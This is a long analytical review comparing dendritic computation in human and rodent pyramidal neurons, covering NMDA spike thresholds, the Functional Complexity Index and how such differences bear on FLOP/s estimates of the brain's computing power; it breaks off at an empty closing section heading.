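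Yoon also stimulated basal and oblique dendrites in layers 2/3 and 5 of adult rats. The threshold again fell with distance from the trunk, so the rule seems to hold in both species. However, the threshold could fall at the same rate in both species and still be higher in one, and a threshold measured in millivolts at the soma doesn't show how many synapses a branch needs. Yoon's results therefore contradict the idea that most human cells can't produce NMDA spikes, but not the idea that they need more synapses than rodent cells to do so.

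Yoon's stimulation was also very concentrated. Human dendrites have an average of 0.88 synapses per micrometre, so 30–50 µm of dendrite holds about 26 to 44 synapses, and 20–35 active spines would be roughly four fifths of them. A branch can reach its threshold with fewer active spines, but we don't know how often so many neighbouring synapses are active together in a living brain.

Yoon saw no XOR-like response to tuft input. This is only weak evidence against the dCaAP, because the recordings came from the soma, which many dCaAPs never reach. Yoon also activated the spines on a branch almost simultaneously, and in Li and colleagues' simulations XOR failed when all the synapses in a pathway were active at once.

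### Tumour and epilepsy tissue differ

Yoon recorded 43 cells from five tumour patients and 129 cells from 17 epilepsy patients. Doctors had judged all the tissue to be free of disease, but NMDA responses had a higher threshold in the epilepsy group at every distance from the trunk. The slope was the same in both groups.

The epilepsy group's cells were also generally harder to excite. They had lower input resistance, needed more current to fire, and produced about half as many output spikes at the smallest current that made them fire (2.1 versus 3.9). Their output spikes lasted about 15% longer. Resting voltage did not differ significantly. The two groups of cells came from somewhat different depths, but most of the differences remained after Yoon accounted for depth.

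Epilepsy drugs could be responsible, since many of them make neurons less excitable. Tumours can also change nearby synapses, so the difference could come from either group. With only five tumour patients, a few unusual people could have strongly affected the averages.

These results weaken the common assumption that healthy-looking tissue from epilepsy patients and tumour patients is interchangeable. They also affect the comparison with rodents, because Testa-Silva and colleagues used tissue from both groups. If epilepsy or its drugs raise the threshold for NMDA responses, cells from the epilepsy patients would have made human dendrites look less excitable than they normally are. The best check would be to compare tumour patients' tissue alone with rodent tissue, using the same method.

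### Calcium from output spikes

An output spike that travels back into the dendrites also lets in calcium, which helps strengthen or weaken synapses there. Szöts and colleagues mapped this calcium in their 43 human cells, up to 263 µm from the soma, after triggering one or three output spikes.

On the main apical dendrite, the calcium signal averaged 52% of the cell's maximum in the first 50 µm and 68% in the next 50 µm, then declined. Oblique dendrites followed a similar pattern but had larger signals within 100 µm of the soma. Three output spikes let in more than twice as much calcium as one, but the signal peaked in the same place.

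The calcium signal can rise along the dendrite even as the spike weakens. If the same amount of calcium enters through each unit of membrane area, the rise in concentration is proportional to the dendrite's surface-to-volume ratio, 4/d, where d is its diameter. In the cells the team traced, the average diameter fell from 2.3 µm in the first 25 µm to 1.3 µm in the next 25 µm, enough to make the rise 1.8 times as large. Further out, the weaker spike opens fewer calcium channels. Szöts and colleagues did find larger signals in thinner dendrites over the stretch where the signal climbs to its peak, but diameter accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

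The kinds of calcium channel also seem to vary along the dendrite. Blocking T-type channels, which open at relatively low voltages, reduced the signal throughout the first 150 µm. Blocking N-type channels had its largest effect near the peak, but this result comes from only two cells.

Rodent studies usually find the peak at around 100 µm from the soma, so the pattern looks much the same in both species. *Spread of dendritic excitation in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons* also reports that in living rats, calcium from output spikes stays close to the soma. But the human cells in this comparison were unusually shallow, with somas about as far below the surface as those of Larkum and colleagues' rat cells. Human dendrites near the soma can therefore behave like rodent ones when the distance to the surface is about the same, but the comparison doesn't cover deeper human cells, whose apical dendrites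 are much longer.

The team also recorded in fluid with 3 millimolar calcium, whereas Testa-Silva and colleagues used 1.2 millimolar to match the fluid around the brain. The higher concentration probably made the signals larger but is less likely to have moved the peak.

### What is conserved, reduced and unsettled

The strongest evidence that human and rodent dendrites are similar comes from sodium spikes, which Gooch and colleagues recorded in the apical dendrites of both humans and rats. NMDA responses also vary with distance in a similar way in the two species, and the calcium signal from output spikes has a similar shape near the soma.

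NMDA spikes are probably harder to trigger in human basal dendrites because the branches are wider, and the wider spacing between synapses could make triggering them even harder. A human branch has about 40% as many synapses as a mouse branch of the same length, so if a spike requires twice as many active synapses in the human branch, it requires about five times as large a share of the branch's synapses. If each human synapse is three times as strong as a mouse one, that fivefold difference falls to less than twofold.

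It is still unclear how large this disadvantage is in a healthy brain. An experimenter could settle this by using the same laser method on human and mouse branches of known width and counting how many spines each needs to trigger an NMDA spike. It is also unclear whether the disadvantage reduces the number of NMDA spikes a whole neuron can produce, since a human neuron has more dendrite on which they can start. Nobody can yet count NMDA spikes across a whole human neuron, so estimates come from simulations.

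## Simulations: how many independent units, and how hard to imitate

Two studies have used simulations to compare whole human and rat neurons. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Eyal and colleagues counted how many NMDA spikes a simulated cell can produce at once without the spikes merging. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues measured how badly an artificial neural network imitates a simulated cell. The second study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and under a new title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

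Human neurons scored higher than rat neurons in both studies. But Aizenbud and colleagues took their human synapses, and at least two of their 12 human cells, from the work of Eyal and colleagues, so the two results are not independent.

### Building a model of a human neuron

Eyal and colleagues modeled six neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the human temporal cortex. In 2016 they had fitted membrane properties to existing tracings of these cells and estimated the low capacitance that Oláh and colleagues later failed to find in patches of membrane. The new models had sodium and potassium channels near the soma, so they could fire output spikes, but the only nonlinear parts of their dendrites were the NMDA receptors. The results therefore depend heavily on how strong the synapses are.

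To estimate this strength, the team used recordings from ten pairs of human neurons in which one cell excited the other. A synaptic signal rises and falls faster at the soma if it starts nearby, so its shape gives a rough idea of where the synapses are. The recorded signals best matched synapses about 140 µm from the soma. The team then adjusted the simulated synapses until the model's response resembled the recorded one. Nobody had traced the ten receiving cells, so the team used one of the six modelled neurons to represent them all.

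Assuming that a human connection consists of five contacts, as in rodents, the AMPA receptors at each contact have a peak conductance of 0.88 nanosiemens (nS), compared with 0.3–0.5 nS in rodent models. A different number of contacts would change the estimated strength of each contact but would hardly change that of the whole connection. By this estimate, a human connection is about twice as strong as a rat one.

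In a separate experiment on the NMDA receptors, the team stimulated axons near the apical dendrites of three cells, at two places each, and recorded the response before and after a drug blocked the AMPA receptors. They then placed 15 to 30 synapses on a traced model of one of these cells, at random positions near the stimulating electrode. They adjusted the synapses' properties to fit the recordings, and repeated this from 60,000 random starting points. A typical good fit had an NMDA conductance of 1.31 nS per contact, about three times the value in rodent models. The same settings also reproduced the other five recorded responses.

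The fit also gave a steeper dependence on voltage. The fraction of NMDA receptors free of magnesium followed the same kind of equation as in Testa-Silva and colleagues' simulations:

B(V) = 1 / (1 + 0.28 · e^(−γV))

where γ sets the steepness. The team's value for γ was 0.077 per millivolt, while a standard value from earlier work is 0.062. With the standard value, the fraction rises from 4% at −70 mV to 51% at −20 mV, an increase of about 11 times. With the human value it rises from 1.6% to 43%, or about 27 times. A steeper rise makes the difference between a quiet branch and a spiking one more abrupt.

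It is doubtful that this steepness is unique to humans. Eyal and colleagues describe it as greater than in rodents, but also write that their value lies within the rodent range. They estimated this value from a fit in which the number, positions and strengths of the synapses were all unknown.

Stronger synapses largely make up for the greater size of the human cells. One active synapse raised the voltage in its spine head by about 13 mV in the human models and 10 mV in rat models, but the rise at the soma was about 0.3 mV in both. A simulated human neuron had a 50% chance of firing when about 135 synapses were active together. In a rat model, it took 125 synapses if they were scattered and 145 if they were clustered. The simulated human neuron is therefore about as easy to fire as a rat one, and the two differ mainly in what happens in their dendrites.

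### Twenty-five spikes at once, or fourteen

The team counted an event as an NMDA spike if the local voltage stayed above −40 mV for at least 20 milliseconds. They counted two spikes as independent if the voltage at the branch point between them stayed below −40 mV. They then searched, partly by hand and partly with an algorithm, for the largest set of branches that could spike together and remain independent.

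The six human models could produce 24.8 independent spikes on average, compared with 13.7 for three rat models. One human cell could produce 28. Human cells have more basal branches that end in a tip (44.5 on average, compared with 31.4 in rats), and these end branches are also unusually long, which isolates them from each other.

This definition is strict, as Eyal and colleagues point out. If the spikes did not have to happen simultaneously, the number of separate units would be closer to the number of branches. Constrictions, which are narrow stretches in the shaft of a dendrite, could also add to the count. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* reports that they are abundant in human cortical neurons and proposes that they divide single branches into several compartments with high input resistance, each able to produce its own local event. Nobody has yet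 measured how many such compartments work independently.

The spacing of synapses suggests a lower number of independent units. In the human models, an NMDA spike took about 20 synapses on a 20 µm stretch of dendrite, or 14 on an end branch. At the density Loomba and colleagues measured, 0.88 synapses per micrometre, a 20 µm stretch has only about 18. A typical stretch could therefore produce a spike only if nearly all its synapses were active at once, and sometimes not even then. A longer stretch would have enough synapses, but fewer such stretches fit on a dendritic tree, and more widely spaced inputs are less effective at starting a spike.

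The models also simulate a neuron without background activity. In a living brain, this activity would make spikes harder to trigger but also isolate the branches more. Shapira and colleagues add that inhibition can change the number and size of the compartments, so a neuron may have no fixed number of units.

Even if a human neuron could produce 25 NMDA spikes at once, it would seldom need that many to fire. In the simulations with clustered input, about seven clusters of 20 synapses made the soma fire half the time. Additional NMDA spikes might add output spikes but would make little difference to whether the cell fires. Shapira and colleagues describe the count as the number of NMDA spikes a cell can produce without firing, but the 2018 definition doesn't require that the cell stay silent. The count is better understood as a measure of how finely the tree is divided than as a description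 of its normal activity.

The 1.8-fold human advantage is also based on models of just nine cells, and the models came from different sources. Two of the three rat models came from one earlier study of the touch cortex and the third from another, each with its own synapses and membrane properties. A fairer comparison would apply the same fitting procedure to cells from both species.

### How much the count adds to storage capacity

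More units could allow a neuron to store more information. Eyal and colleagues used a capacity model in which they set m, the number of subunits, to the number of independent NMDA spikes. Kanari and colleagues later applied the same model to the number of branches.

They assumed that a human neuron has 25 subunits and 30,000 synapses, and a rat neuron 14 subunits and 10,000 synapses. They also assumed one possible input for every five synapses. These assumptions gave 234,000 bits for the human cell and 63,000 for the rat cell, a ratio of 3.7. Shapira and colleagues later wrote that the same method gives a tenfold increase, which does not match the 2018 figures.

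The formula gives the same results as the paper when applied to its numbers, so it can also show how much each assumption contributes:

| Subunits | Synapses | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10,000 | 63,000 bits (the rat cell in 2018) |
| 25 | 10,000 | 78,000 bits |
| 14 | 30,000 | 189,000 bits |
| 25 | 30,000 | 234,000 bits (the human cell in 2018) |
| 14 | 12,000 | 76,000 bits |
| 25 | 15,000 | 117,000 bits |

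Going from 14 to 25 subunits raises the capacity by only about 23%. Nearly all the rest of the gain comes from the assumption that the number of synapses triples, which the electron microscope data contradict. The last two rows instead use Loomba and colleagues' estimates of 12,000 synapses for a mouse neuron and 15,000 for a human one, which reduces the human advantage from 3.7 times to about 1.5 times.

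This capacity is an upper limit on what a cell could store through its wiring. A cell would reach it only if every possible input could connect to every subunit and the cell's output reflected every difference between arrangements. Because the capacity measures storage, a neuron with a higher capacity does not necessarily perform more operations per second.

### Training a network to imitate a neuron

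Counting NMDA spikes leaves out how the units interact and what the soma does with their signals. Aizenbud and colleagues tried to capture a neuron's whole input-output relationship in one number, the Functional Complexity Index (FCI). They reasoned that an artificial network with a fixed architecture, trained to predict when a neuron fires, should make more errors if the neuron's behaviour is more complex.

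They built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. Every model had a membrane capacitance of 1 µF/cm², a membrane resistance of 20,000 Ω·cm² and an internal resistivity of 150 Ω·cm. Sodium and potassium channels in the soma and axon produced output spikes. They adjusted the density of these channels to the size of each dendritic tree, since a larger tree draws more current away from the soma.

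They then placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite. The synapses on the human cells had the properties that Eyal and colleagues had inferred, and those on the rat cells came from an established model of rat cortex.

Each synapse was active at random times, at an average rate that rose and fell. A neuron's firing rate alone might affect how easy it is to predict, so the team chose input rates that made every neuron fire about once per second. For each neuron, they ran 12,000 simulations of ten seconds each, about 33 hours of activity in total.

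The network that learned to imitate these neurons had three layers of 128 units. It was a temporal convolutional network, a type that detects patterns over a stretch of recent time. It received the same input as the simulated neuron and had to predict the voltage at the soma and, for each millisecond, whether the neuron fired. The team trained it on 10,000 of the simulations, used 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

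The network gives each millisecond a score, and a higher score means a higher predicted chance of a spike. The team judged these scores by the "area under the curve" (AUC). The curve plots the share of real spikes the network detects against the share of silent milliseconds it wrongly flags, as the threshold for predicting a spike is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 1 means that every millisecond with a spike scores higher than every silent one, and guessing gives 0.5.

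All the networks had an AUC close to 1, so the team spread out the small differences with a logarithm:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 · (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an FCI of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an FCI of 1. A higher FCI means the neuron is harder to imitate.

### Scores of 0.38 and 0.22

The human neurons had an average FCI of 0.380 and the rat neurons 0.224. These averages were the same in the preprint and the journal version, according to the scores for all 24 cells in the team's data release, *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face. The lowest human score, 0.315, was above the highest rat score, 0.251.

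| Layer | Human | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The FCI scale is logarithmic, so the 1.7-fold ratio between scores of 0.38 and 0.22 has no simple meaning. Converting the scores back gives an AUC of 0.9942 for the human neurons and 0.9972 for the rat neurons. The shortfall from a perfect AUC is 0.0058 for the human neurons, roughly twice the 0.0028 for the rat neurons.

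These numbers can also be expressed in milliseconds. The neurons fired about once per second, so there were about 1,000 silent milliseconds for every spike. In an average second, the network gave a higher score to about 5.8 silent milliseconds than to a typical spike in a human neuron, compared with about 2.8 in a rat neuron. Some of these silent milliseconds may come just before or after the spike. If so, the network predicted the spike correctly without pinpointing its exact timing, and part of the FCI could reflect errors of only a few milliseconds.

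The score also depends on chance in training. The team trained three networks on each neuron, from different random starting settings, and reported the best score. For one rat layer 5 cell, the three scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.315. That spread is larger than the difference between the averages for rat layer 5 and rat layer 2/3, which the team reports as just statistically significant (p = 0.048, with three cells per layer). The finding that layer 5 cells are the most complex in rats is therefore weakly supported. The species difference of 0.156 is more than twice the spread, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

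The difference between humans and rats also doesn't seem to depend on when training stopped. The journal's figures use the best results from the first 500,000 training steps, but some networks kept improving slightly after that. With the improved networks in the Hugging Face release, the averages would be 0.378 for humans and 0.220 for rats.

The scores depend on the network. A very powerful network would predict all the neurons well, and a very weak one would predict them all badly, so either could hide the differences between neurons. As Dolan reports in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (2026), the team chose three layers as a middle ground. They also tried networks with two and seven layers on some of the neurons, and the order of the scores stayed almost the same. The order of the neurons is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between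 their scores.

### Does shape or synapse type explain the gap?

The human and rat models differed only in their shape and their synapses, and the number of synapses followed from the length of the dendrites. To separate the two, Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 neurons rat synapses and trained the networks again. These are results from the preprint:

| | Average FCI | AUC | Silent milliseconds scored above a typical spike, per second |
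|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells, human synapses | 0.380 | 0.9942 | 5.8 |
| Human cells, rat synapses | 0.261 | 0.9967 | 3.3 |
| Rat cells, rat synapses | 0.224 | 0.9972 | 2.8 |

About three quarters of the gap in FCI disappeared. The remaining gap was statistically significant (p = 0.022), so shape makes some difference by itself. But the network's shortfall was now only about 19% larger for human cells than for rat cells. Most of this gap seems to come from layer 2/3, where human cells with rat synapses scored about 0.32 and rat cells 0.21. In the other layers, the averages were about 0.24 for human cells and 0.23 for rat cells.

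The team then tested which property of the human synapses was responsible. They modeled two hybrid synapses, one with a rat synapse's weaker conductances and a human synapse's steeper voltage dependence, and the other with human conductances and rat voltage dependence. Neurons with either hybrid scored only slightly higher than neurons with rat synapses. The large increase appeared only when synapses had both the stronger conductances and the steeper voltage dependence.

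The hybrid models do not support the preprint's conclusion that the steeper response of the NMDA receptors is the main cause, because a steeper response had little effect without stronger conductances. They do show that the result depends on the steeper response. If human receptors respond no more steeply than rat receptors, the correct model for a human neuron is the hybrid with strong conductances and rat steepness, which lacks most of the extra complexity from the synapses.

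This is a serious weakness, because the evidence that human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage is a fit to recordings from a few cells. Aizenbud and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Testa-Silva and colleagues, who found NMDA spikes harder to trigger in human branches. A direct measurement would be simple in principle. An experimenter could pull patches of membrane from human and rat dendrites, apply glutamate, and measure the current through the NMDA receptors at a series of voltages.

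To find out which aspects of shape matter, the team measured 58 features of each dendritic tree and compared them with the FCI. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor, accounting for 74% of the variation in FCI (R² = 0.74). The number of branches between two forks accounted for only 29%, and their total length for 45%. Area combined with the length of the longest such branch accounted for 81%, and the best set of four features for 88%.

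These percentages probably overstate how well shape predicts complexity. The 58 features form 1,653 possible pairs, and the best of so many will fit 24 cells fairly well partly by chance. The preprint also reports that 23 features explain the variation completely, but almost any 23 features would, because an equation with 23 coefficients and a constant can match any 24 values exactly.

Among the larger sets of features, cells scored higher if more of their dendritic length lay between forks and less in end branches or in the first stretch from the soma. This fits poorly with the count of NMDA spikes, in which long end branches help make the units independent. The two measures may disagree because a very isolated branch counts as a separate unit but has little influence on the output, so a network can ignore it and still predict the spikes well.

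### What the simulated neurons leave out

The models in the FCI study had no sodium or calcium channels in their dendrites, so they could not produce the sodium spikes that Gooch and colleagues recorded in both species, the calcium spikes of rat layer 5, or the dCaAP of human layer 2/3. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that few models of these channels have been checked against recordings.

The omission probably affects the layers differently. In layer 5, where dendritic spikes drive bursts more readily in rats than in humans, adding these channels might make the rat cells harder to imitate and narrow the gap between the species. In layer 2/3, adding a dCaAP to the human cells could widen the gap, because the network would have to learn that stronger input can have less effect.

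Because every neuron has the same membrane, differences in the score cannot come from doubtful measurements of capacitance. But this choice also leaves out better-supported differences, such as the greater influence of HCN channels in human layer 2/3 and their lower density in the far dendrites of human layer 5. The shared membrane also doesn't match the human synapse strengths, which Eyal and colleagues inferred from models with about half the capacitance. At the usual capacitance, the same synapses produce smaller brief signals than those recorded.

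The number of synapses is a bigger problem. The simulations used one excitatory synapse per micrometre of dendrite, which is close to the measured human density of 0.88, but mice have 2.15. If rats are similar to mice, the simulated rat neurons had less than half the realistic number of excitatory synapses. Simulated human neurons with twice as much dendrite as the rat neurons received twice as many synapses, although reconstructions of real tissue suggest a difference of about 25%.

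Larger dendritic trees had more inputs in the simulation, so the correlation cannot show whether a neuron was harder to imitate because of its dendritic area itself or because the network had more inputs to process. The best check would be to repeat the study with measured synapse densities for each species. The extra synapses could make the rat neurons more complex, and their closer spacing would also make it easier for nearby inputs to start an NMDA spike.

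The inputs were also random. In a real brain, the pattern of synaptic activity depends on what the animal sees or does, and neighbouring synapses may be active together more often than by chance. Such clustered input would produce more NMDA spikes, which could raise the two species' scores by different amounts.

Finally, a neuron that is hard to imitate need not be powerful. The output of a program that scrambles its input can be almost impossible for a network to predict, even if the program does nothing useful. The simulated neurons don't scramble their input in this way, but the FCI does not measure whether their complexity helps with any task. It also does not give the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce a neuron, which estimates of the brain's computing power require.

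The Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, posted on AlphaGalileo, overstates this evidence. It says that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of other mammals, but the study compared them only with rat neurons. Much of the difference may be due to size, and testing whether humans are unusual would require comparisons with macaques or other large-brained animals. The release also equates how hard a neuron is to imitate with its computing power.

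### Neurons outside the cortex

Most detailed models of human neurons are of cortical pyramidal cells, but some now cover other types. According to Shapira and colleagues, a calculation of storage capacity for pyramidal neurons in the CA1 region of the hippocampus also gave humans a large advantage over rats. That advantage, too, will depend on how many synapses each cell is assumed to have.

In models, human Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, also appear to have a greater capacity than those of mice. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that human neurons in general are more complex than rodent ones. That generalization seems premature, because simulated human neurons from the striatum, a region below the cortex that helps select actions, appear to behave much like those of mice. So a human-to-rodent ratio found for one cell type can't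 be applied to the whole brain.

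## Do rodent-based models understate the computing power of the human brain?

Researchers usually express the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second a computer would have to perform to do what the brain does. Some estimates rely heavily on data from rodent neurons and others use almost none, so a difference between human and rodent dendrites affects some estimates more than others.

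Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviews the main methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task a human brain can. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in a bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need fewer. Extra complexity in human neurons therefore raises the estimate only if the brain's tasks depend on it.

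### Where rodent data enter the estimates

The most common method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith assumes that a human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Simulating a spike takes one FLOP if the spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for more complicated effects at the synapse. These assumptions give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

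Carlsmith's estimate depends little on rodent data. It uses the number of synapses in the human brain, and its low firing rate is based mainly on a calculation by Lennie (2003) from the cortex's energy use. Lennie found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith also cites firing rates recorded in rats, but the formula doesn't depend on how rat dendrites work.

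The other method multiplies the number of neurons by the cost of running a model of one:

FLOP/s = neurons × FLOP/s per model neuron

The result depends almost entirely on the choice of model. These are Carlsmith's figures for 100 billion neurons:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
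| Hodgkin–Huxley model (ion channels, no dendrites) | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network imitating a rat layer 5 cell | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 cell | perhaps 10¹³ | perhaps 10²⁴ |

The last two rows are based on models of rat dendrites. The deep network comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), in which Beniaguev, Segev and London trained networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a rat neuron, millisecond by millisecond. Their method was the forerunner of the Functional Complexity Index (FCI). Carlsmith used a 2020 preprint of the paper, in which the network had seven layers of 128 units.

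The network's size determines how much computation it needs. In the first layer, each of the 128 units combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers take another 3.4 million of each. The total is about 18 million FLOP per simulated millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ per second.

When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors' dependence on voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. A deep network was therefore needed mainly because of the NMDA receptors.

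### What Carlsmith made of dendrites

Carlsmith says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires, but he doubts that they increase the amount very much. One reason is an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. In most theories of dendritic computation, each subunit adds up some of the cell's inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Because the branches form a tree, a cell cannot have more subunits than inputs.

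Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Without dendrites, it needs 1,000 additions and about 10 operations for its threshold function, or 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten subunits raises the total to 1,120, because each subunit needs 10 operations for its own function and one more to add its result at the soma. Even with one subunit for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

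This limit depends on the program processing every input at every time step. If it processes an input only when a spike arrives, as in the synapse-counting method, the additions require much less computation, but the program may still have to update the subunits every millisecond. Carlsmith notes that a hundred or a thousand subunits could then raise the total by a similar factor.

The deep network is the main evidence for a much higher estimate of the computation required. Carlsmith found it suggestive but gave it limited weight, because the work was new, a smaller network might have been enough, and the network was trained to predict the exact timing of spikes when the brain may often need only their rate. Carlsmith considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for the brain, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹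 FLOP/s is needed. The estimate for firing decisions does not adjust for differences between human and rodent dendrites.

### The argument that the estimates are too low

The case for such an adjustment goes like this:

1. Human pyramidal neurons have more independent dendritic subunits than rodent ones.
2. They are harder for an artificial network to imitate.
3. They produce an additional kind of dendritic spike, the dCaAP.
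4. The neuron models behind the estimates leave these features out.
5. The estimated cost per neuron is therefore too low.

The estimate that human cells have more subunits than rat cells, about 25 compared with 14, comes from simulations in which every branch received ideal input. Neurons in a living brain may use fewer subunits, and some of those may have little effect on the soma.

A 2026 study by Noguchi and colleagues, described in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, provides better evidence that living animals use dendrites separately from the soma. The researchers recorded voltage in parts of single hippocampal neurons while mice explored virtual surroundings. In familiar places, the dendrites' activity generally matched the soma's. When the mice entered a new place, some dendrites changed their activity to represent it before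 the soma did, and when the reward moved within a familiar place, some kept traces of the old pattern. These results count against leaving dendrites out of a model altogether. But because the animals were mice, the results are not evidence that a human neuron needs more subunits than a rodent one.

The claim about imitation rests on the FCI scores. But a neuron can't necessarily do everything that a network predicting its behavior can do. Carlsmith makes this point about the earlier work with the example of a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's other jobs even if forecasters need the supercomputer to predict it. BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), an announcement of the FCI study, nevertheless describes a single human cortical neuron as having abilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network.

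A critic in the online discussion *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* likewise warns against using the 2021 result to compare the useful complexity of neurons and artificial networks. A fairer comparison would also measure how many simulated neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. If each is bad at imitating the other, the number of units needed mostly reflects how different they are.

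Only one laboratory has reported the dCaAP in human tissue, and rat hippocampal cells produce a similar spike. Including it would also add almost nothing to the computation a model requires.

Not all existing models leave out these complications. The synapse-counting method doesn't model dendrites, but the rat cell that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated had sodium and calcium channels in its dendrites, which the human cells in the FCI study lacked. The seven-layer network from Beniaguev and colleagues reached an accuracy (AUC) of 0.9911 on the rat cell, while a three-layer network averaged 0.9942 on the human cells. By this crude comparison, the rat model behind the 10²¹ estimate was harder to imitate than the human models that supposedly show the estimate to be too low. The inputs and training differed between the studies, so a direct test could change the ranking, but it would be wrong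 to raise the rat-based estimate by the human advantage found in the FCI study.

### What a correction would do to the numbers

Suppose that all these objections fail and the computing power needed per neuron rises in proportion to the length of its dendrites. Human layer 2/3 neurons average 11.6 mm of dendrite and mouse ones 5.5 mm, a ratio of 2.1. The rat-based estimate then rises from 2 × 10¹⁰ to 4.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, and from 2 × 10²¹ to 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. If computing power instead rises with the number of subunits, the ratio is 25/14, or 1.8, and the estimate for the brain becomes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

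It would be a mistake to multiply the two ratios and conclude that a human neuron costs 3.8 times as much. The subunits are pieces of the same dendrites, and human cells have more of them partly because their dendritic trees are larger. Dividing length by subunits gives about 0.46 mm of dendrite per subunit in humans and 0.39 mm in rodents, so a human subunit is about 1.2 times as long. If a subunit's cost depends on its length, the total for the cell goes up by 1.8 × 1.2, which is just the original 2.1. (The lengths are from mice and the subunit counts from rats, so the match is only approximate anyway.)

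The correction for length doesn't belong in the synapse-counting method either. In that method, a longer dendrite matters only because it can hold more synapses, and the formula already starts from the number of synapses in a human brain. Multiplying by 2.1 would count the extra synapses twice. It would also exaggerate the difference, because a human neuron seems to have only about 25% more synapses than a mouse neuron.

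The 1.7-fold ratio between the human and rat FCI scores can't be used to correct rodent-based estimates either. The same fixed network imitated both species, so it did the same amount of arithmetic for each, and a higher score meant only that it made more errors. To turn the difference into FLOP/s, researchers would have to choose a level of accuracy and find the network that reaches it with the least computation for each species.

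Shapira and colleagues found that deeper networks imitated both rat and human neurons better, but at each depth they did worse on the human neuron, so matching the rat result would take more layers. In the type of network Beniaguev and colleagues used, going from three layers to seven would increase the computation by only about a third, because most of the arithmetic is in the first layer. Doubling the number of units in every layer would multiply it by about 2.7. Imitating a human neuron could therefore take slightly more computation than imitating a rat neuron, or considerably more, depending on whether the network needs more layers or more units per layer.

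Carlsmith's cost of 11 FLOP per subunit allows a separate check with a much simpler model. Suppose that each synapse receives one spike per second, costing one FLOP, and that the program updates the soma and every subunit once per millisecond:

| | Rodent neuron | Human neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Subunits | 14 | 25 |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| FLOP/s for the soma | 10,000 | 10,000 |
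| FLOP/s for subunits | 154,000 | 275,000 |
| Total FLOP/s | 176,000 | 300,000 |

In this example, simulating the human neuron takes 1.7 times as much computation as simulating the rodent neuron. Leaving out the human neuron's subunits would cut its requirement twelvefold, from 300,000 to 25,000 FLOP/s. Whether a model includes dendrites at all therefore affects the estimate much more than which species the dendrites come from.

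Both effects are small compared with the spread of published estimates. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers four orders of magnitude, and the deep-network figure is eight orders above 10¹³, whereas doubling an estimate raises it by only 0.3 of an order. In the synapse-counting method, the number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, and the computation per spike by a factor of a hundred.

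Fişek and Häusser's suggestion that a small difference per cell could add up across the brain doesn't change this. Doubling the FLOP/s for every neuron only doubles the brain's total, however many neurons it has. A small advantage per cell might have larger effects on what a network can learn, but that is not a claim about FLOP/s.

Other choices in the deep-network estimate could easily cancel a correction of this size. Only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites, so it makes little sense to assign each of them as much computation as a large pyramidal cell. Counting only the cortical neurons lowers the estimate from 2 × 10²¹ to about 3 × 10²⁰.

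A more efficient program would also lower the figure. The network's inputs are spikes, so in most milliseconds most of them are zero. If each input were active about once per second and the program skipped the zeros, the first layer would require almost no computation and the total would fall by more than 60%.

### Reasons for no correction, or a downward one

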